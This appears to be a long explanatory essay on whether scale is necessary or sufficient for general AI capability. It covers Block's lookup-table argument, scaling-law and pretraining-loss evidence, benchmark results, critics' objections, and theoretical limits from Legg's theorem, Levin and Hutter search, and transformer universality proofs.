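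The relevant measure is then how fast the required resources grow as the conversation gets longer. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square, and exponential if each additional sentence multiplies the requirement. Going from 50 judge's sentences to 100 increases Block's tree from 10⁷⁵⁰ entries to 10¹⁵⁰⁰, but only quadruples the work of a program whose work grows with the square of the length. A standard transformer's requirements grow polynomially, because its parameters stay the same however long the conversation gets, and the total work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows roughly with the square of the length.

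Penrose could have claimed that every program that passes must be exponentially inefficient, and so not much better than the lookup table. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this. The claim is false if the brain, with its 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, is itself an efficient computer. Proving the claim would also be extremely hard, because mathematicians can't yet prove much simpler statements of this kind. In a footnote, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with another possibility, that an efficient program exists and would need only modest scale to run, but finding it would take exponential resources.

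Some philosophers go further and treat efficiency as a sign of real thought, arguing that a compact program has no room for stored answers and so could pass only if it represented concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but takes no position. Block had already offered a dilemma. If intelligence requires avoiding exponential growth, people may not qualify, since our own methods may also need exponentially growing resources on long enough problems. If it only requires postponing that growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too. The first half of the dilemma is still a reason to be wary of defining intelligence by a growth rate. The second half looks weaker after Shieber's calculation, because a table can't postpone the growth for long, and Block never showed that compression would let it do so without turning it into a different kind of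 program.

### Could the table be intelligent after all?

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, doubts that the table is as stupid as it seems. He first objects to Block's way of filling it, which has people imagine every reply in advance. He argues that the judge would really be talking to those people after a delay, so entering the machine in a Turing test would be cheating. He proposes a source of replies that doesn't need people to write them.

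Suppose researchers write an intelligent program that talks like Aunt Bertha. It repeats a cycle in which it reads a message, works out a reply and updates its memory. A compiler, the software that translates and optimizes programs, could replace the first cycle with a separate branch for every possible message. Within each branch the message is known, so the compiler can work out the reply and the updated memory in advance and store them. It then does the same for each later message until it has covered the full hour of conversation. The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these messages, print this reply", which is Block's table. Ordinary compilers use modest versions of the same steps to speed programs up, and no step changes what the program does. McDermott finds no plausible step at which the intelligence could disappear, so he concludes that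 if the original program had mental states, the table does too.

Block's best reply, in a footnote to the 1981 paper, is that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". It therefore doesn't matter whether the table came from a team of programmers or an intelligent program. A series of small steps can also add up to a large change, even if no single step makes the difference. Here the steps move the thinking from the conversation to the construction of the table. If the judge asks for 40,803 divided by 203, the original program does the division, while the table prints 201 because the compiler worked out that answer beforehand, as it did for every other question.

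McDermott has a strong point against people who infer stupidity from the tree. Any program that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, and a tree can represent all of its possible conversations, even if it is an ordinary intelligent program. Block's conclusion follows only for a machine that literally stores the replies. Even if McDermott is right about that machine, its intelligence came from the original program rather than from storage, since the compiler had to run that program through every possible conversation to fill the table.

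The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to Block's argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. On this view, Block's example supports a form of behaviourism. The objection depends on finding a difference in behaviour that a bigger table couldn't remove. Block had considered two candidates. The machine knows nothing about events after its construction, but a castaway who had been away for 25 years would also be ignorant of recent events, and the programmers could choose to imitate one. The machine also runs out of replies after an hour, but programmers could extend the table to cover any chosen human lifespan, and no human being could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A difference that appears only after a human lifespan can't be what makes people intelligent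 during their lives.

### Is a language model a lookup table?

A trained language model also uses a large store of numbers to reply to arbitrary messages, but the store is far too small to be a complete table. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages of 500 characters, by McDermott's count of letters, digits, punctuation and spaces. Even if opening messages were limited to Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, the model would have only one bit for every 60 sentences. The 3-billion-parameter model described earlier would have one bit for every 20,000. The training text could not have supplied all the replies either, because twenty trillion tokens make fewer than a trillion sentences of 20 words, less than a thousandth of Block's total. The model therefore has to compute its replies, using the same parameters for a vast number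 of different messages.

This doesn't show that the model is intelligent. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist from the 1960s, could respond to any message with about two hundred lines of code, mostly by spotting key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. A small program that answers everything badly is easy to write. A small store is evidence of something better than memorization only when the model also replies sensibly to a wide range of unfamiliar questions. The count is also consistent with a model that has memorized answers to common questions and uses shallow rules for many others. Block himself imagined such a hybrid, which combined a limited set of trees with ELIZA's tricks.

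For any given language model, some enormous lookup table would match it over conversations of limited length. The same is true of every computer program, so this is not a criticism specific to language models.

### In principle and at feasible scale

A method is sufficient in principle if some finite amount of a resource, however large, would make it work. It is sufficient at feasible scale if that amount is at most S. Lookup tables are sufficient for capable behaviour in principle, but far from sufficient at feasible scale. On Block's figures, a table for an hour of conversation needs at least 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, while the largest memory that could answer in time holds about 10¹³⁶ bits on Shieber's calculation. A short program with an astronomical running time can likewise be sufficient in principle but need too much compute to be feasible.

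So saying that scale is sufficient in principle means very little unless one specifies the method and its rate of growth. For tables, counting sentences gives the growth rate, and ten times the memory lengthens Shieber's conversation by 0.2 seconds. No comparable calculation gives the training compute at which a language model would become generally capable, because the scaling laws predict only its loss.

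## Whether affordable scale is sufficient

With unlimited storage even a lookup table would do, so the practical question is whether a better method can reach general capability at a scale somebody can pay for. The method in dispute is usually the one behind today's leading language models. Developers train a transformer to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The argument that this will be enough has three premises:

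1. Prediction error falls predictably as scale increases.
2. As the error falls, the model can do a wider range of tasks, until it is generally capable.
3. The scale this takes arrives before money, data or power runs out.

### The record of general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could exploit more computation later overtook those programs. This record favours methods that make good use of compute, which needn't be language models. Sutton doubts that language models are the right path, because they learn to imitate people rather than learning from the results of their own actions.

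Language models have a strong recent record in software and mathematics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later its successor could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. But software and mathematics are also the fields where a program can most easily check an answer, so they are the easiest to improve by reinforcement learning. Success in these fields is therefore weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

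### Prediction error is still falling

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. His post published OpenAI's pretraining losses, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

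Most of that fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. People who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains were wrong, at least about OpenAI.

But the first premise is about scale, and OpenAI plotted its losses by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or a different mix of training text, since a model that trains on more code will get better at predicting code. The best evidence for the premise is still the controlled experiments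 behind the scaling laws, in which researchers kept the training method fixed and varied only parameters and data.

### From lower error to broader ability

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index is Anthropic's own and combines the results of many benchmarks.

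| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long written reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher, as the second premise implies. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

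So ability has at least one source besides lower error. This weakens the forecast, because the scaling law covers only pretraining. It doesn't weaken the sufficiency claim much, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and is part of the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement about doubled once at each of two companies, in 2024 at OpenAI and only in late 2025 at Anthropic. He suspects that both got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, neither speedup is a good guide to progress over the next few years.

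The gain in ability from a given drop in loss also seems to vary. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but measures of capability haven't accelerated nearly as much. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the older pace. Nobody has derived the loss at which a model becomes generally capable, so we don't know whether 0.70 would be low enough.

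### Humanity's First Exam

A model might prove theorems and still have gaps that disqualify it as a general intelligence. Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for such gaps with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs without steam or saying which way an arrow points. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least one model in their panel got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. They then asked 18 models every question six times, without letting them use tools.

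The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times running, which requires 16 correct answers. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 85%.

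People weren't held to this standard. Each person answered each original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time, so the exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. It is also biased against models, because it uses questions that models had failed. The exam is more useful for showing that people and models fail at different things. People did worst on logic and symbol manipulation and best on pictures, and the order was reversed for models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

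Extra reasoning barely helped with vision questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-in-a-row score on these questions rose from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. This is probably because writing more text about an image can't recover a detail that the network failed to detect.

Inference compute is therefore a poor remedy for this weakness, but the weakness has shrunk quickly in newer models. On the same vision questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and Fable 5.2 62.4%. We can't tell from the exam whether training compute, better image data or a change of design produced these gains. The gains are evidence against the idea that the method is stuck at a fixed level of perception.

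### Algorithms or compute

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan attributes the efficiency of Anthropic's recent training mainly to rapid algorithmic progress. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold at which some American AI laws begin to apply. That is less than the dense trillion-parameter model compared earlier would need. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

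Google DeepMind explained its progress differently. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. The two accounts are compatible, because Kaplan described several years of progress at one company and DeepMind described a single model at another. Both companies also have an interest in how outsiders see their progress, and neither has published enough for anyone to check how it divides the credit.

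Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are all high but vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, but gets 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That method measures how fast other developers can catch up to an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first.

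"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates usually includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and models by combining each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions may be quite different at the frontier.

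Scale could still be sufficient even if better algorithms accounted for most of the progress. Suppose the training recipe of 2024 would produce general capability at 10²⁹ FLOP, and a better recipe does it at 10²⁷. The older recipe would still have succeeded at the larger scale, even if nobody ever tests this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as shifting the curve that relates compute to capability, so that each level of capability takes less compute. Such a shift makes the third premise easier to satisfy.

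Algorithmic progress creates a different problem for supporters because it keeps changing the method M. If M means the methods of 2020, the successes of 2026 are poor evidence for it, because they depended on later inventions. If M includes anything researchers may yet invent, the claim amounts to little more than a prediction that AI research will succeed. A reasonable compromise is to let M cover pretrained transformers with reinforcement learning, and ordinary refinements of both. The claim would then be false if general capability required something outside that family.

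Some gains can't be divided neatly between algorithms and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters at 10²⁵. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over older LSTM networks grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Such improvements are worth much less to someone with little compute. Finding improvements also takes compute, since researchers have to test ideas by training models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

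### Money, data and power

The scaling law shows why the third premise depends on better algorithms. Halving both of the law's penalties takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and so roughly 50 times the training compute. At constant prices, this would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to $50 billion, and a second halving would raise it to $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion. At that level of spending, only the first halving is conceivable. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers would gain a factor of 50 in a little over two years without spending more on a run.

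Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. They can therefore grow faster than the chip supply for a few years by taking a larger share. After that, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips and utilities can supply power. Anthropic lists chip and power constraints as possible causes of a stall, although it considers a stall unlikely.

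Text may run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion, so one sevenfold increase would use up most of the stock and a second would far exceed it. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss of value, and can also train on images, video and model-generated text. It is uncertain how far generated text can replace human text, but it probably works best where a program can check the results.

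Even an accurate estimate of how much scale the world could afford wouldn't settle the third premise, because nobody knows how much general capability requires.

### The critics

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question didn't specify which resource would be scaled or how far, so respondents may have had different reasons for doubt. The answers also predate the results from 2026, so they are weak evidence about what researchers think now.

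Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but become unreliable further away, because they don't learn abstract rules that hold for every case. More data covers more cases, but he expects some will always be left out, so he recommends combining networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. The exam results give some support to his argument. In 8% of wrong answers, models missed a changed detail and gave the familiar answer to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise.

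However, the evidence on rule-following now counts against Marcus. Without running any code, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families, which include reordering strings and applying arbitrary rules. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures in simple text procedures, as one would expect if scale, or something that comes with it, improves rule-following. Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" also no longer fits the results.

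Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, used to stress that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models now write much longer answers than this and get them right, so the assumption that errors are irrecoverable must be false. Models often correct their own mistakes.

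LeCun's stronger argument is that visual data contains a great deal about how objects move and fit together that nobody writes down. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, comparable to all the text in a large training run. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn by predicting the physical world in abstract terms, which would take a different architecture.

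The visual errors in the exam fit this argument, as do results from other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that, for 61.8% of its counting questions, none of the eight models it first tested gave a correct answer on any attempt. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53% of failures on intuitive visual reasoning were perceptual. But *FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra outscored people on spatial relations, such as which object is closer, by 94.2% to 87.2%. On harder questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, it led by 85.6% to 71.3%. The model had no explicit three-dimensional input or special geometric component. LeCun is probably right that text alone is a poor source of such knowledge. But current models also train on images, and these results don't show that they need a new architecture to learn it from images.

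Ilya Sutskever's argument is harder to answer, partly because he concedes more. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He later added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

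Sutskever thinks current models lack the ability to generalize as well as people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first. This would explain how a model can excel on tests and still make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

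The achievements of 2026 don't refute Sutskever's claim that scaling leaves something out, because a model that had practised enough could have produced them, but they do make the claim less important in practice. If developers can supply practice for most of the tasks that people do, a system that learns inefficiently could still meet a performance-based definition of general capability, at great expense. It would fall short on new tasks that it had no way to practise. A good test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job, with about as much instruction as a new employee gets, and check whether it was competent after a few weeks. If successive models needed less and less instruction, that would count against Sutskever's claim, but if they kept improving only at what they had practised, he would be right.

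## Mathematical limits on how small a general intelligence could be

Only a proof could show that scale is necessary for every possible method. Mathematicians have proved lower limits on how long a program must be, how many steps it must take and how much memory it must use, but a system can often avoid one of these limits by using more of another resource. Whether a general intelligence could be small therefore depends on which resource "small" refers to.

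### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) whether a short program could be a very general predictor. Prediction is a reasonable stand-in for intelligence, because choosing a good action involves predicting its consequences. Legg argues that his results also apply to reinforcement learning for the same reason.

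The predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and guesses what comes next. Some program generates the sequence, and the length in bits of the shortest such program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. (The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which is part of c below.) The predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. Legg proved that:

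if a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its own complexity is at least n − c

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong:

1. Take any predictor, p, and ask for its first guess. Write down the opposite symbol.
2. Show p that symbol and ask for its next guess. Write down the opposite again.
3. Continue forever.

A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping each prediction, so the sequence is more complex than p by at most a constant c. If p had a complexity below n − c, the sequence would have a complexity below n, and p would have to learn it. But p gets every symbol wrong, so its complexity must be at least n − c.

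Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last symbol it saw. A program that flips its guesses produces 101010..., an easy pattern to continue. A slightly longer predictor can recognize alternation, but flipping its guesses gives another sequence that it can't learn. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the flipping program can calculate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

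Legg also showed that a predictor about n bits long is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing symbols forever. The predictor stores h, runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, and waits until h of them have produced enough symbols. It then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Without h, it would have no way to determine when to stop waiting, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, so for n = 1,000 the whole predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

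### How much the theorem rules out

This necessity claim holds for any possible method, but the theorem doesn't establish which n general intelligence requires. At 16 bits per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter model described earlier already has a description of about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6 gigabytes. Legg's theorem shows only that such a model can't learn every sequence that programs much larger than that could generate. Nobody has shown that general capability requires learning all of those sequences.

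A predictor that learned every sequence of even modest complexity would have to crack good random number generators. Programmers often produce random-looking numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The program that does this is short, so its output has at most modest complexity. Yet Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a good generator's output looks random to any reasonably fast program that lacks the key. People certainly can't predict such sequences, but we count them as generally capable.

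The sequences that require a long predictor are also very unusual. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches those symbols. Only sequences that take longer to compute can require a long predictor. At 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, the 100th symbol alone takes about 10³⁰ steps, over ten thousand times the arithmetic in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. We are unlikely to come across many such sequences, since something in the world would have to do all that computing.

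A short predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. A program that looks for repetition will eventually learn to predict an endlessly repeated string of a billion random bits, but it has to store those bits as it learns them from the data. Legg's theorem therefore limits how small a learner's initial program can be, and that program may be much smaller than the system it becomes.

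Legg also showed that beyond some n (probably around 1,000), no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If there were a proof, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. That would give the predictor a short description, which the first theorem rules out.

The same reasoning applies to any claim that general intelligence requires a program of some minimum length. Suppose mathematicians agreed on a brief formal definition of general capability and proved that every capable program has a complexity of at least a million bits. They could then never prove that any particular program was capable. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through proofs until it found a program proven capable, and that short program would describe the capable one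 in far fewer than a million bits. The mathematicians would have to rely on experiments to show that a program was capable.

### Short programs with enormous running times

With unlimited time, a very short program can solve a wide range of problems. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a method due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin's search runs every possible program in parallel and checks whatever they produce. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so short programs run most often. If some program of l bits can find the answer in t steps, including the check, then:

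search time ≤ 2ˡ × t

The search program itself needs only enough code to list programs, run them and check their answers. It contains no knowledge of any subject.

If the right program is 20 bits long, the search is at most about a million times slower than running that program directly, which may be tolerable. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text. Even if the right program finished in a single step, the search could take as much computing as 10²⁷⁵ training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The search is so slow partly because it uses no information from near misses. Training a neural network is much more efficient because each error indicates how to adjust the parameters.

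Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2ˡ. His program spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time limit, another tenth calculating those limits for the current input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. On large enough inputs, it typically takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. It also adds a fixed delay that roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof. Hutter calls the bounds on such constants "tremendous", and for a 1,000-bit proof the bound on the delay is more than 10³⁰² steps.

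Hutter's method also implies that a single program can be nearly the shortest for a given problem and, on large enough inputs, nearly the fastest. Longer programs save only a fixed number of steps. This favors small systems in principle, but the fixed number can be so large that the short program would take too long to be usable.

Neither method would be generally capable even with unlimited time. Levin's search needs a way to check answers and Hutter's needs a formal specification of the problem, but much human work, such as comforting a friend or running a meeting, has neither.

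### The length of a fast program

A more useful question is how short a program can be if it also has to be fast. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, because it ignores running time. Finzi and colleagues show the problem with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network is hardly more complex than the short program that produced it. But that program takes thousands of hours of computing to run, which is too long for a player who has to move within a few minutes.

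Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program, which they call the data's epiplexity, measures how much structure a learner with limited time can find.

In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes emerge that move and collide in regular ways. A predictor with unlimited time can apply the rules over and over, but one with less time does better if it includes descriptions of the shapes and how they behave. This can make it a longer program than the one that generated the data.

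Little is known about how long a fast program must be. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, the length must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. (Their proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.) For 10¹⁴ bits of data, the base-2 logarithm is about 47. They consider this a very modest amount of structure, far below the growth they see with some natural data. The proven minimum is therefore too small to support a claim that a fast general intelligence needs billions of parameters, though the true minimum may be large.

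Running time has its own, firmer limit. Flipping a predictor's guess takes almost no computation, so Legg's argument also produces a sequence that takes barely more time to generate than the predictor takes to run. No predictor can learn every sequence that takes substantially more time to generate per symbol than the predictor spends on each prediction. As with program length, this limit applies to predicting every sequence, and general capability requires much less.

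### Fixed-size transformers with more memory

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. One known example has only 15 internal states and two symbols, and its 30 rules fit into about 180 bits.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) used Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to run this machine without further training. A language model with a bounded context can respond to only finitely many different inputs, so Schuurmans added an outside memory that held the tape and a prompt for each of the 15 states. At each step, a simple script inserted the current symbol into the current prompt, and the model's reply specified what to write, which way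 to move and which prompt to use next. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), the text itself served as the memory. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system.

A table of 30 rules is also universal, so these experiments don't show that universality requires a large model. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision can carry out any computation if its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, is long enough. Their construction has one layer and uses the window as a queue. The network reads the oldest token, applies a rule and adds a new token at the end, so the contents of the tape keep circulating. The window has to grow with the memory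 that the computation needs, but not with its running time. Such a transformer could run Levin's search, which Li and Wang point out would give it a form of general reasoning ability in principle, though it would be as slow as that search.

The construction adds its own delay, because each step of the original machine can take as many tokens as the window holds. Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces the number of tokens per step to an arbitrarily small power of the memory used. Smaller powers require more attention heads or layers, so a larger network can shorten the running time. If the power is 0.1, a computation with a million memory cells takes about 4 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

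In May 2026, Cui, Wei and He, in *Position* (2026), objected that many such proofs don't describe any single model. The proofs allow the context window or the numerical precision to grow with the problem, which amounts to using a different transformer for each input length. Li and Wang's transformer, for instance, needs a new positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token is, whenever the window gets longer. A deployed model has a fixed window, so its power depends heavily on what happens when the text no longer fits:

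| How the system handles long text | Memory it can use |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | A fixed amount, however long the input |
| Slides the window along and adds new tokens at the end | An amount proportional to the input |
| Reads from and writes to an outside memory | Unlimited |

A system that relies on summaries can't even check whether two strings of arbitrary length match. The second method needs only a transformer that sees two tokens at a time. So Cui and colleagues' objection is correct about the proofs, but it doesn't support the claim that a general intelligence needs many parameters, because changing how the system manages memory can make it far more powerful without changing the transformer.

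Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning, but that a system that adds a memory and simple tools can perform any computation. They also tested three language models on expressions with up to 30 operators, comparing answers given in one response with answers from a loop in which the model chose one operation at a time and a script wrote each result back to memory. At 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the loop sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because one mistake at any step ruins the answer.

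### Running a program and finding it

A universal machine with 180 bits of rules could run a generally intelligent program, if there is one, but someone would have to put that program on the tape. Likewise, a network with an outside memory could run such a program with very few parameters, but a fair measure of its size also includes any program and knowledge in the memory. The universality proofs don't bound how large those must be.

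Training may also fail to find a program that a network could run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers against experiments. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Researchers often show that a task is easy by choosing a network's parameters by hand, and training may never reach those values. On parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the trained transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that training was the obstacle.

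Sometimes training finds the right algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which explores a maze by following each path to its end before backing up, and apply it to mazes it hasn't seen. But there is no general theory of when this happens. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls connecting the formal results to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

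Another parity problem shows that finding a solution can take more memory than storing it. A learner has to discover a secret string of n bits. Each example is a random n-bit string, labeled by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the secret string also has a 1. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), about n + 1 examples are usually enough if the learner can store (n + 1)² bits and solves the examples as simultaneous equations. Raz proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

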